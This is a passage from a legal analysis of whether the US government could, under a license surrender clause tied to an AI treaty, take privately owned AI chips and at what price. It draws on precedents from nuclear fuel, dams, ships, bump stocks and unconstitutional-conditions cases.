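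The government pays the licensee's net investment, which is roughly what the company spent on the project less depreciation and certain reserves built up from its earnings. The payment cannot exceed the property's fair value, and it excludes goodwill, future revenue and any value from the license itself. If a company's net investment in a dam is $40 million, but the dam would sell for $250 million because it produces cheap power, the government would pay $40 million. If the dam were worth $30 million, the government would pay $30 million.

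The government also owes severance damages for harm to property that the company keeps but that depended on the dam, such as a power line left with no electricity to carry. It must take over the contracts that the company made with FERC's approval. These terms apply to private licensees, while a public owner such as a city can claim fair market value.

The low price applies only at the end of the license. The federal government, a state or a city may condemn the dam earlier, but it must then pay ordinary just compensation. The licensee therefore has decades to earn back its investment before the low price applies.

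The United States appears never to have completed a takeover when a license expired. Any federal agency can recommend one, and if the agency asks, FERC must delay a new license for two years and notify Congress. The regulation on CustomsMobile provides for a takeover only if Congress authorizes it. If the government does not take over the project, FERC can license the existing owner again or choose a competitor, who must pay the owner what the government would have paid. In the meantime, the owner operates under annual licenses on the old terms.

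FERC has also claimed the power to end a project without compensating the owner. Its policy statement asserted that it could refuse a new license if no conditions would make a dam serve the public interest, and that it had authority over decommissioning (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, 1994). In 1997, it relied on this position to order the owner of the Edwards Dam in Maine to remove the dam. The owner settled and gave the dam to the state, which had it demolished in 1999. Widerschein (2019) describes it as the first dam removed under FERC's asserted power to compel removal without compensation, and notes that the legal questions remain unresolved. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the owner should have been compensated.

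The U.S. Code also gives the government a separate emergency power over licensed dams, which looks more like relocation. If the president finds in a written order that national safety demands it, the government may occupy a dam for as long as necessary and then return it. The government must pay for the use at a rate based on a reasonable peacetime profit, plus the cost of restoring the property, minus the value of any useful improvements it made.

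### Fox River Paper

*Fox River Paper Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1927) is the Supreme Court decision that most directly supports setting a takeover price in advance. Wisconsin required a permit to dam a navigable river, and applicants had to agree that the state or a city could acquire the dam years later at a price defined by statute. Paper manufacturers with a dam on the Fox River argued that this condition took their property in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment.

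The Court upheld the law. State law determines whether a landowner may dam a river that borders their land, and Wisconsin's courts had decided that nobody could do so without the state's permission. The companies therefore had no right to a dam, so the condition took no such right from them. Because the state could have refused permission, it could also attach conditions to it.

*Fox River* shows that a government can agree on a future price with a license holder and later rely on that price. But the reasoning depends on the companies having had no right to build without a permit. A company that buys a rack of AI servers in Texas today does not need anyone's permission, so a court could not simply apply the decision to it.

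### Ships and aircraft

The government can requisition merchant ships without relying on any license or agreement. Section 56301 of the shipping title of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Transportation requisition ships owned by US citizens, including those under foreign flags, as well as ships registered or under construction in the United States. The power applies once the president proclaims a national emergency or proclaims that national defense makes requisition advisable. The government can take title to a ship or only use it. It owes just compensation either way, but the amount excludes any increase in value due to the emergency. As with nuclear material, an owner who rejects the government's figure receives 75% of it and can sue for more.

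The government used this power in 1942, when the War Shipping Administration requisitioned nearly all of the country's ocean-going merchant ships. It usually took the use of a ship and left title with the owner, and shipping companies often kept operating the ships for the agency.

Some shipowners had agreed in advance to accept a lower price if the government acquired their ships. Under the Merchant Marine Act of 1936, the government subsidized the construction of ships in American yards. The contracts limited what the government would pay if it later acquired a subsidized ship to the depreciated construction cost, less the depreciated subsidy. An owner who built without a subsidy could still claim just compensation.

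The Defense Department uses contracts to secure access to civilian aircraft. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, commit particular planes and crews to military transport in a crisis. In return, they can compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. With the Secretary of Defense's approval, the head of US Transportation Command can activate any of three stages, which range from a regional crisis to national mobilization. An airline then has 24 to 48 hours to make its planes available, depending on the stage.

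The airlines keep title and possession, fly the planes with their own crews and are paid for each mission. The department activated the fleet for the Gulf War in 1990, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021, when it called on 18 aircraft from six airlines. The airlines thus commit to providing a service for a few months. An airline would presumably want far more to promise to give up the planes permanently.

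### Dangerous pathogens

Laboratories must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to end its registration must first transfer its stocks to another registered laboratory or destroy them. If officials suspend or revoke the registration, the laboratory must stop work at once, secure the material and follow their instructions for disposing of it. A diagnostic laboratory that finds one of these pathogens in a patient's sample normally has seven days to transfer or destroy it.

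The federal rules on dangerous pathogens do not provide for any payment to a laboratory that must surrender a pathogen. The CDC enforced these rules in 2007, when it stopped Texas A&M University's work with such pathogens after the university failed to report infections among its staff. A frozen culture usually has little market value, so laboratories have had less reason than a chip owner would to fight over compensation.

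### The terms compared

| Property | Trigger | What the holder must give up | Payment | Has the government used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear material | War or emergency declared by Congress | Possession of the material | Just compensation for property and damage | Trigger probably never met |
| Special nuclear material | License revoked, or a case of extreme importance | Possession of the material | Statute covers only use of the facility | Apparently not against a power plant |
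| Special nuclear material | Agency decides it is necessary under atomic energy law | Title or any lesser interest | Just compensation | No known use against a power plant |
| Hydropower project, private licensee | License expires, with two years' notice | The project | Net investment up to fair value, plus severance damages | Apparently never |
| Hydropower project | President's written order on national safety | Temporary possession | Reasonable peacetime profit, plus restoration | No known use |
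| Dam under Wisconsin's permit law | State or city chooses to buy after a set period | The dam | Price defined by statute | Supreme Court upheld the condition in 1927 |
| US merchant ship | President's proclamation | Title or temporary use | Just compensation, without any emergency increase | Yes, on a very large scale from 1942 |
| Airliner in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Military activates the fleet | Transport service; the airline keeps the plane | Contract rates, plus access to peacetime business | Yes, in 1990, 2003 and 2021 |
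| Registered pathogen | Registration ends | The stock, by transfer or destruction | None | Yes |

### How far chips resemble these cases

AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that the US government never owned. In that respect they are more like today's reactor fuel than that of the 1950s, which companies held on loan from the government. Utilities now buy uranium on the world market and pay commercial firms to enrich it, so most of their fuel has never belonged to the government, but it is still subject to recapture. The power to take nuclear material survived the move to private ownership, although the government must now pay for what it requisitions.

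A more important difference is that federal control of nuclear material began in 1946, before there was a civilian industry, so no utility ever bought fuel free of conditions. The 1964 act gave companies title for the first time, and they welcomed it even with a requisition power attached. Chip owners already have full title, so a surrender clause would offer them nothing comparable unless the government added a benefit.

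Nuclear fuel also has fewer holders than AI chips. The United States has fewer than 100 commercial power reactors, and regulators already know where the fuel is. The MIRI draft treaty would cover clusters at many universities and small companies. Nuclear recapture powers would be much harder to use without detailed licensing and inspection.

Hydropower offers the best precedent for paying owners less than market value, but a hydropower licensee gets the use of a stretch of public river, often for 50 years, and much of the dam's value comes from that privilege. Nvidia's customers get nothing similar from the state. Chips also last only a few years, so a takeover after several decades would be pointless, and two years' notice would use up much of a chip's working life. Congress could adopt the net-investment formula without the long license, but chip owners would not have the long period in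 which dam builders recover their costs.

The severance rule may be more useful, because a data center without chips still has its power contracts, cooling equipment and debts. A law that paid only for the chips would leave the owner with most of those costs. Congress was willing to cover losses of this kind in the hydropower statute.

Merchant ships are the closest match on ownership because, like chips, they are commercial goods that are privately built and bought. A law can authorize the government to take them without the buyer's prior agreement. A similar requisition law for chips could cover those already in American data centers, which a surrender clause would miss. The government would have to pay just compensation, so a clause could mainly add a lower price, along with practical duties such as registration. Ship owners accepted a lower price in advance when the government had helped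 pay for the ship. Congress could try the same with chips by attaching the clause to subsidies or tax credits for data centers.

The government requisitioned ships to sail them, and it usually returned them after the war. But under an AI treaty, it would take chips mainly to prevent anyone from using them for large training runs. It would get little benefit from the chips it paid for, and it might never return them. The nuclear and pathogen rules are better models because they also aim to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. However, plutonium and Ebola are dangerous in themselves, while 16 AI chips in a university laboratory are probably running something harmless.

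Under the pathogen rules, a laboratory that leaves the program can transfer its stock to another registered laboratory. A chip statute could similarly let owners who cannot meet the new security requirements sell to an approved data center. The buyer would then bear much of the cost instead of the Treasury. Owners might get a poor price, though, if many had to sell within the MIRI draft's 120 days.

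The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is the closest to a voluntary surrender clause. The government also buys computing from the largest chip owners. In 2022 the Defense Department awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Those four and Meta own AI chips that would cost roughly $400 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Access to government contracts might persuade them to accept inspections or to reserve some capacity for an emergency, but it probably would not persuade them to promise the chips themselves.

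## Does a buyer who knew about the clause lose the right to compensation?

Suppose a company in Texas buys AI servers in 2027 under a license that contains a surrender clause. Two years later a treaty takes effect, and the Commerce Department orders the company to hand over the servers. The company asks for their market value, which is more than the clause provides. Government lawyers reply that the company knew about the clause when it bought the servers.

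That reply could mean that the company had notice of the clause, so the order did not upset any reasonable expectation. It could mean that the clause limited what the company owned, so the company never had a right to keep the chips once a treaty took effect. It could also mean that the company agreed to give up its claim to compensation. Judges and lawyers often treat these arguments as one, but they lead to different results. The argument from agreement depends on what the government may demand in return for a license, which a separate body of law governs.

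A buyer's notice of the clause counts under the *Penn Central* test, but courts do not normally apply that test when the government physically takes property, so proving notice does little to defeat a physical-taking claim. A limit on title is a much stronger defense because the Fifth Amendment protects only property. An owner who never had the right in question has no claim for either a physical or a regulatory taking.

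As the law stands in December 2026, notice of the clause would probably protect the government from compensation claims if the government restricted how owners used their chips, but not if it kept the chips. A precisely written clause might limit the buyer's title, but no court seems to have accepted that argument for ordinary goods that people could lawfully keep until some later event.

### Three batches of pesticide data

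Pesticide makers cannot sell a product until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it, and they must support each application with research. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. The law allowed the EPA to use those data to consider a competitor's application, and to disclose some of them to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that this took its trade secrets. Justice Blackmun's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. But whether the EPA had taken them depended on when Monsanto submitted the data, because Congress changed the rules in 1972 and 1978.

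Monsanto lost its claim over the data it submitted from October 1978 onward. By then the statute gave a company ten years of exclusive use for data on a new active ingredient. Competitors could then rely on the data, but until the fifteenth year they had to offer to pay. The EPA could disclose much of the safety data to the public at any time. Monsanto knew these terms when it submitted the data, so it could not reasonably expect more protection than the statute gave.

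Monsanto had a much stronger claim for data it submitted from October 1972 through September 1978. During those years the statute let companies mark material as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing it or using it for a competitor without consent. Blackmun held that this explicit guarantee created a reasonable expectation. If the EPA broke the guarantee, that would be a taking unless the payment Monsanto could get from competitors through arbitration covered the loss.

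Monsanto also lost on data from before October 1972, even though the pesticide statute then contained nothing about how the EPA could use or disclose such data. A general criminal law punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority, but Blackmun did not regard it as a promise of confidentiality. He reasoned that the industry had long attracted public concern and regulation, so Monsanto should have seen that the government might later favor disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*, Justice O'Connor (1984) dissented alone on this point because she thought Monsanto had good reason to expect confidentiality.

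The government's best authority for denying compensation to a buyer who knew about the clause is the ruling in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* on pesticide data submitted after the 1978 amendments. Justice Blackmun's opinion found no taking when a company knows the conditions, the conditions rationally relate to a legitimate government interest, and the company voluntarily submits its data to gain the economic advantages of registration. A chip buyer who reads the surrender clause and signs the license seems to meet this standard.

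But Monsanto had given the EPA information, and it kept its own copies, factories and products. Blackmun decided the case on the company's expectations and did not consider what would follow if officials had taken its equipment. He also rejected the EPA's argument that the federal registration scheme had displaced the company's property rights under state law. If Congress could do that, he wrote, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality".

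As with the 1972–1978 data, a careless promise could cost the government money. If the Commerce Department assured buyers that their chips could stay in their own buildings, a later order to move them would upset an expectation the department had created. BIS avoided this problem in May 2026 by letting operators keep using chips of doubtful legality only "until further notice".

### Property acquired after the rule

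In 2001, the Supreme Court refused to hold that notice of a rule always defeats a claim for compensation. If it always did, a government could adopt any rule, however harsh, and owe nothing to people who acquired property afterwards. According to Quimbee's *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, a case brief for students, a company bought coastal land in Rhode Island in 1959, and a state agency designated 18 acres of it as protected wetlands in 1971. When the company ceased to exist in 1978, title passed to its only shareholder, Anthony Palazzolo. The state would not let him fill the wetlands, and its highest court had held that he could not challenge a rule older than his title.

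The US Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that some rules are unreasonable however long they have been in force, and that later owners may challenge them too. He added that a blanket bar on such challenges would hurt whoever owned the land when the rule took effect, because that person could no longer pass on everything they had owned before. He also wrote that a rule does not become a built-in limit on title merely because the property changes hands. The Court sent the case back to the state courts to apply *Penn Central*, and Palazzolo eventually lost.

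Justice O'Connor's concurrence in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) said that the date of purchase still matters when a court judges an owner's expectations, though it does not settle the case. Justice Scalia thought the date should not matter at all. The Court quoted O'Connor's opinion with approval the following year, so a chip buyer's knowledge of the clause remains relevant under *Penn Central*.

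Kennedy's concern for the earlier owner has less force for chips, because paragraph 7 of the sample clause covers only chips that the holder acquires after the clause exists, and the manufacturer will not yet have made most of them. But his other point applies fully if everyone who wants more than 16 H100-equivalents has to accept the clause, because it then works like a general law. *Palazzolo* suggests that a court should then ask whether the terms are reasonable, even if the buyer read them.

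### Should owners of movable goods expect less?

Government lawyers could make a version of the notice argument even without a surrender clause, based on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas bought two beachfront lots for $975,000, and a new state law then barred him from building on them. The Supreme Court held that a rule leaving land with no economic use is a taking, unless the restriction was already part of the owner's title.

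Writing for the majority, Justice Scalia distinguished land from personal property, meaning movable goods. He reasoned that because states have traditionally had a great deal of control over commerce, an owner of goods ought to know that new regulation might even make them worthless. He said this applied "at least" to goods whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That describes unsold chips in Nvidia's warehouse better than chips in a data center, which earn money by running.

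Scalia's remark would help the government defend a ban on large training runs. Owners who paid extra for fast networking between their chips would lose much of its value, but a court could reply that people who buy commercial equipment take the risk of regulation. The remark is much less useful if officials take the equipment, because Scalia was writing about regulation, and someone who expects rules to reduce the value of a machine may still expect to keep it. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the government must pay for raisins it required growers to hand over.

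### Banks, rifles, trawlers and barges

Large compensation claims against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims and, on appeal, to the Federal Circuit. The Federal Circuit has often ruled for the government when the owner was in a heavily regulated industry, but its reasons have varied.

For a government that wants to take possession of chips, the most useful of these cases concerns a failed savings bank. In November 1989, federal officials took over the California offices of Saratoga Savings and Loan, and by the following June they had liquidated most of its business. Saratoga's parent company argued that this was a permanent physical occupation, which courts treat as a taking regardless of the public benefit. Judge Clevenger (1992), in *California Housing Securities, Inc. v. United States*, ruled that the government owed no compensation. When Saratoga opened in 1983, the law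 already let officials take control of an insured savings bank if unsafe practices had substantially dissipated its assets. The right to exclude others is an essential part of owning property, but Saratoga never had a right to exclude the government in those circumstances.

That reasoning relies on a limit in Saratoga's title, but Clevenger mixed in the other two arguments. He wrote that Saratoga had chosen to enter a closely supervised industry and could not have expected compensation, which is an argument from notice. He added that Saratoga had given the government the right to seize it in exchange for deposit insurance, which is an argument from agreement. The Federal Circuit's 1994 decision about another bank, *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States*, shows that the trial judge in that case also combined the missing right to exclude with the owner's low expectations. Because the judges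 did not separate these grounds, it is hard to tell whether notice alone would have been enough.

Clevenger distinguished Saratoga from the Pewee Coal Company, which the government had to compensate after seizing its mine to prevent a strike. Pewee was already in business when the government gained the power to seize the mine, while Saratoga accepted the risk of seizure from the start. A company that already owns AI chips when Congress passes a surrender law is in Pewee's position, but one that buys chips afterwards can be compared with Saratoga.

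The comparison has weaknesses. Officials could seize Saratoga only for specified reasons, mainly its own financial trouble or misconduct, and the bank could contest the seizure in court. A treaty would trigger a surrender clause against owners who had done nothing wrong. The receiver of a failed bank also pays its creditors and leaves any surplus to the shareholders, whereas the government would keep surrendered chips. Still, the Federal Circuit used this reasoning again in *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022), holding that regulated financial companies cannot exclude the government when the law allows officials to put them into conservatorship or receivership.

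The decision in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) depended more clearly on the limits of what the company owned. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had given Mitchell Arms permits to import semi-automatic rifles from Yugoslavia. In 1989 it suspended and then revoked the permits because it had decided that the rifles were not suitable for sport. The Federal Circuit held that owning a rifle does not include a right to import it and sell it in the United States. Mitchell Arms could do that only because of the permits, which were always subject to ATF's control. The court also mentioned that the company knew this when it entered the business, but its main reason was that the government had withdrawn a permission and left the rifles with their owner.

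The court reasoned similarly in *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States* (2004). The company had converted a 369-foot ship to catch mackerel and herring in the Atlantic and obtained federal permits. In 1997 Congress canceled the permits and barred ships of that size from the fishery. A trial judge awarded the company about $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the permits were not property and that title to a ship does not include a right to fish in federal waters. Congress had asserted control over the fish in those waters in 1976, before the company acquired the ship. The court never reached the question of the company's expectations, so its costly preparations did not help it.

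Congress could rely on these two cases if it made large AI training runs a licensed activity. An owner who lost the license would lose permission for those runs and keep the chips. But neither case supports taking the chips, because the arms importer kept its rifles and the fishing company kept its ship.

*Maritrans v. United States* (2003) is the case that depended most on notice. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, required oil barges to have double hulls and phased out those with single hulls. Maritrans, which owned a fleet of single-hulled barges, sought compensation. The government argued that the company had no protected property because shipping is so heavily regulated. The Federal Circuit disagreed, since Maritrans plainly owned its barges, but still ruled for the government under *Penn Central*. It did so because officials had been discussing double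 hulls since the 1970s, so the company could have expected the requirement, and because the barges at issue had lost only about 13% of their value.

Chip owners could cite *Maritrans* to show that regulating an industry does not by itself end ownership of its equipment, while the government could cite it to show that years of public debate may be enough notice when a rule causes a modest loss. By 2026 there had been plenty of public debate about limits on AI, including a bill in Congress to pause its development. A buyer could hardly claim that new rules on training were a surprise, but might still be surprised by an order to surrender the chips.

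### Bump stocks and the limit on title

A bump stock is a device that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used rifles fitted with them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department issued a rule classifying bump stocks as machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986. Owners had until March 26, 2019 to destroy their devices or leave them at an ATF office, and the government offered them no compensation. The rule is the closest recent federal law has come to an uncompensated surrender order for goods that people had bought openly.

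Some owners sued. Judge Kaplan (2019), in *McCutchen v. United States*, dismissed their claim in the Court of Federal Claims, mainly because the government was using its police power, its general power to protect health and safety. On appeal, Judge Taranto (2021), in *McCutchen v. United States*, reached the same result for a different reason. The 1986 ban was older than the bump stocks covered by the rule, and the owners accepted that the department had interpreted the ban validly. Their title had therefore always been subject to the ban, so they never had a right to keep the devices, and the government had not taken any such right from them.

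Notice alone would have been weak support for this result. Between 2008 and 2017, ATF had issued ten letters classifying various bump stocks as legal, including the ones at issue, so a buyer who relied on them had a fair argument for expecting to keep the device. But Taranto focused on what property rights the owners had and gave very little weight to their beliefs about the law. He held that the letters created no property right, because ATF had warned in its handbook that it could correct a mistaken classification.

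Taranto emphasized that the ban was very specific. It defined the forbidden devices by how they physically worked, and the department was interpreting that definition rather than using discretion to pursue a broad goal. The Federal Circuit had held in *Preseault v. United States* (1996) that general legislation authorizing an agency to regulate in the future did not limit an owner's title. A surrender law that only told the Commerce Department to control AI chips "in the national interest" would not limit a chip owner's title either.

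The opinion also contains some support for reserving a power in advance. During the Iran hostage crisis, federal regulations made court orders freezing Iranian assets void without a license, and the government could revoke any license at any time. An American company obtained one of these orders, and President Carter then canceled them. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the company had no property interest that would entitle it to compensation, because its right had been revocable from the beginning. Banks that held Federal Reserve stock lost a 2019 case over a cut to their dividend for a similar reason. Congress had expressly reserved the right to change the dividend.

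Those two reservations limited rights that the federal government had created, but a chip owner gets title from a private seller under state law. *McCutchen* narrows this difference because bump stock owners had also bought from private sellers, and Taranto accepted that an earlier federal law can limit title to such goods. But if the 1986 ban covered bump stocks, as the court assumed, nobody had ever been entitled to own one. A surrender clause, by contrast, would let people own chips, invest in them and build businesses around them until a treaty took effect.

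The main objection to the title argument is that it could eliminate the Fifth Amendment right to compensation. If any specific law passed before a purchase limits the buyer's title, Congress could declare that every truck sold after next year is subject to seizure without payment, and no buyer would have a claim. *Palazzolo* and Blackmun's rejection of the EPA's argument in *Monsanto* weigh against this. A defender of the title argument could reply that *McCutchen* concerned a ban on dangerous devices, not a scheme to acquire useful goods cheaply, and that courts can tell the two apart. That distinction would protect truck owners, but it leaves open whether courts would treat a law covering AI chips as a ban on dangerous devices or a scheme to acquire useful goods.

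In a *McCutchen* concurrence reproduced by Fed Circuit Blog, Judge Wallach objected to the majority's use of the rule about limits in title because that rule was designed mainly for land. He would have relied on the police power, as Kaplan did. The majority left open whether that power could justify denying compensation. Taranto noted that the Supreme Court has described "public use" as extending as far as the police power does. If the government never had to pay when it acted under the police power, it is hard to see what the duty to compensate would still cover.

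### Decisions from 2025 and 2026

In 2024, the Supreme Court removed the premise of *McCutchen* when it held in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns. The 1986 ban had never applied to them, so it had never limited their owners' title. The Court of Federal Claims revived a related lawsuit it had dismissed in 2019, and in May 2025 it allowed the owners' physical-taking claim to proceed.

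Slide Fire, which made bump stocks, joined that lawsuit and says it had to destroy more than 85,000 of them. It values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $100 million in total. The government argued that there was no physical taking, because a rule requiring owners to destroy or surrender goods does not itself seize anything. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Judge Smith (2026) rejected this argument on June 5 and allowed the claim to proceed. He also allowed a claim for the cost of destroying the devices, on the theory that the government had unlawfully shifted its own expense onto the company.

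The ruling only means that Slide Fire's allegations, if true, could entitle it to compensation. Some of the other owners appealed a different order in the case, but on August 27 the Federal Circuit dismissed the appeal as premature because claims were still pending in the lower court (*The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Judge Prost, 2026). The Federal Circuit has therefore not yet decided whether an order to destroy or surrender goods is a physical taking, a question that the court in *McCutchen* deliberately left open.

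If Smith is right, the government could not avoid paying for AI chips by ordering owners to deliver or destroy the chips themselves instead of sending agents to collect them. Smith also notes in his opinion that when Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully owned, partly to avoid a large compensation bill. The sample clause similarly covers only later purchases.

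The bump-stock litigation also shows that a limit on title depends on the statute that authorizes it. If BIS wrote a surrender condition into export licenses and a court later held that it had exceeded its authority, the condition would probably no longer limit what the buyers owned. The government might then owe full market value, rather than the discounted price it had expected, for chips it had already collected. Under *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a case about the federal eviction moratorium during the pandemic, officials who act within the general scope of their duties can cause a compensable taking even if their action was unlawful.

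The other important recent decision concerns a conditional license. In April 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized Ligado Networks to offer wireless services on certain radio frequencies, provided it coordinated with the Defense Department and other agencies. Ligado says it could never start because the Defense Department was using the frequencies itself and the agencies would not cooperate. The Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2024 that the license could be property as against the Defense Department even if it was not as against the FCC.

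On March 9, 2026, in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, Judge Taranto declined to decide whether Ligado had a property right and sent the question back for more detailed argument. He pointed to a provision of communications law under which a license creates no right beyond its own terms, and asked whether it also rules out claims based on a company's expectations, however much the company has invested. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court relied on similar wording to hold that a permit to graze cattle on federal land created no compensable property in that land.

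Congress could copy such wording into a chip license, but it would probably have less effect. The grazing land already belonged to the government, and Ligado's only claim to the airwaves is its license, whereas a chip owner would also have bought the chip. In two older cases that Ligado relied on, the owners won compensation. One had obtained its property from a private power company and the other through a lease with the Navajo Tribal Council. Taranto noted this difference but did not decide how much it matters.

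Taranto also asked against whom Ligado could enforce its right. The sample clause gives powers to the Secretary of Commerce for a defined purpose. If the Defense Department took the chips to run its own models, the owner could argue that the clause had never limited the owner's rights against that department or for that use. A clause should therefore name every agency that might need to receive or operate the chips.

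### The sample clause in four cases

A chip owner's right to compensation depends on how precise the warning was and on whether the government moves the chips or keeps them. The sample clause is specific because it defines the triggers, deadline, duties and payment. A general warning on a registration form might instead read, "The Holder understands that AI chips may become subject to further restrictions."

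The first case is a buyer who saw only the general warning and must now move a cluster to a monitored facility. The government's best argument is that this is regulation, because the buyer keeps title and can go on using the chips remotely. It could then argue under *Penn Central* that the buyer should have expected new rules, citing the warning, the *Lucas* remark and Monsanto's pre-1972 data. The buyer's best argument is that losing possession makes this a physical taking, so the warning is irrelevant. The buyer could cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court treated even a limited right to enter private land as a physical taking. The outcome may therefore depend on how much control the government gains, which is another reason to let owners choose among private data centers.

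The specific clause gives the government a much better case for relocation. The government could argue that the owner's title never included a right to keep a large cluster at an unmonitored site after a treaty took effect, much as Saratoga had no right to keep federal officials out once the legal grounds for seizure existed. The owner's best reply applies only if the trigger was a declared AI emergency and not a treaty. The owner could then argue that such an open-ended power resembles the general legislation in *Preseault* more than the precise ban in *McCutchen*. Congress could weaken this reply by defining an AI emergency narrowly. Even if the owner won, the award might be small, because the clause already covers the reasonable cost of the move and the owner can still use the chips.

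The owner's case is strongest when the government demands outright surrender after giving only a general warning, and the government should then expect to pay full market value. Such a warning mentions restrictions, not confiscation, and is too vague to limit title. The government would be taking possession of useful goods that the owner bought lawfully. Its best argument would be that the police power lets it remove dangerous things without paying. Kaplan accepted that argument for bump stocks, but the Federal Circuit has not endorsed it, and a university's 16 chips look far less dangerous than a device that speeds up gunfire. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a state ban on bump stocks was not a physical taking, partly because owners did not have to turn the devices over to the state. That reasoning would not help the government here, because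 paragraph 3 of the sample clause requires delivery to the Secretary.

The hardest case is surrender under the specific clause. Suppose the Texas company paid $500,000 for 16 chips and has to deliver them two years later, when they would sell for $350,000. Under paragraph 4, it receives half the purchase price, or $250,000, so the dispute is over the remaining $100,000.

The government would argue that the company bought the chips subject to a power to acquire them at a stated price if a stated event occurred, and that the government is now using that power. *California Housing* and *Dames & Moore* both support the idea that a right can be subject to government control from the start. Under *McCutchen*, a precise federal law can also limit title to goods bought from a private seller.

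The company would answer that it bought lawful machines at the full commercial price and broke no rule. It would describe the clause as a compulsory purchase below market value, written into a license it needed to do business. The owners in *Mitchell Arms* and *American Pelagic* kept their property, Saratoga had got into financial trouble, and the court in *McCutchen* assumed that the bump stocks had been illegal all along. None of these decisions lets the government keep lawful, useful goods from a blameless owner without paying their value.

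The company seems to have the better argument on title, especially if the fixed price is far below the market price. If the two prices were close, little money would be in dispute. If a court agreed with the company, the government would have to argue instead that the company accepted $250,000 when it signed the license. The court would then have to decide whether the government was entitled to ask for that promise.

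## Can the government make consent to surrender the price of a license?

If the clause did not limit what the Texas company owned, the government has to argue that by signing the license, the company agreed to accept $250,000 for chips worth $350,000. Courts usually hold businesses to their bargains, but only the government could issue this license, and the Constitution limits what it may ask for in return.

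Lawyers call this limit the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. A government may not withhold a benefit because someone refuses to give up a constitutional right, even if nobody was entitled to the benefit. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas state college had declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract after he publicly criticized its regents. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even though he had no right to renewal, because the college could not deny it over what he had said. With a surrender clause, the right at stake is the right to compensation for taken property.

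The doctrine would probably let the government require inspections in return for a license to run AI chips, and it might allow forced relocation. It gives the government very little scope to make American owners surrender chips for less than they are worth. Export licenses are the best place for harsher terms, mainly because of who the buyers are.

### The test from building permits

Most of the law on trading property for permits comes from disputes over construction. The Nollan family wanted to replace a small beach house in California with a larger one. The state's Coastal Commission objected that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and would grant a permit only if the family let the public walk across their beach. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled for the family because people walking on the beach can already see the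 ocean. The commission could have required a public viewing spot, since that would have made up for the lost view. A condition must serve the same purpose that would justify refusing the permit, a connection the Court called an "essential nexus."

Even when there is a connection, the government cannot ask for too much. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *PLF and the history of unconstitutional conditions* describes how the city of Tigard, Oregon, demanded part of Florence Dolan's land for flood control and a bike path when she wanted to expand her plumbing and electrical supply store. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted that a bigger store and parking lot could worsen flooding and traffic, but held that the city had not shown "rough proportionality" between its demands and the effects of the expansion. For example, the city had a good reason to keep the floodplain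 free of buildings, but never explained why the public needed access to it.

Coy Koontz wanted to develop 3.7 acres of Florida wetland. The local water district told him to shrink the project to one acre or pay for improvements to public land miles away, and it denied the permit when he refused. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the same test applies even if the owner refuses the terms or the demand is for money. Justice Alito added, in an opinion quoted by Constitutional Law Reporter (2018), that it makes no difference whether the district could have denied the application outright.

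Alito's point means that the government cannot demand an unrelated concession in exchange for a license, even if it could refuse the license. This rules out the simplest defense of a surrender clause, that Congress may allow large private clusters on any terms it likes because it could ban them altogether. But if a condition passes the test, the government owes nothing, even for property the owner has to sign over. For example, a developer whose project will clog a road may have to give up the land to widen it without compensation.

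### Conditions that apply to a whole class of owners

Officials negotiated with Koontz individually, whereas a surrender clause would be the same for everyone who crosses a size threshold. Until 2024, some state courts did not apply the test to such conditions if a legislature had set them. El Dorado County in California charged George Sheetz $23,420 for a permit to put a small prefabricated house on his land. The money was for roads, and the county took the figure from a schedule its elected board had adopted, without estimating the traffic his house would cause.

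In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that its test for permit conditions binds legislatures as well as agencies. Congress therefore cannot avoid the test by writing a surrender clause into a statute. Justice Barrett's opinion gives the example of a planning commission that will issue a permit only if the owner lets it hold its annual holiday party in her backyard. An owner who wants the permit badly enough will agree, so her agreement is weak evidence that she consented freely.

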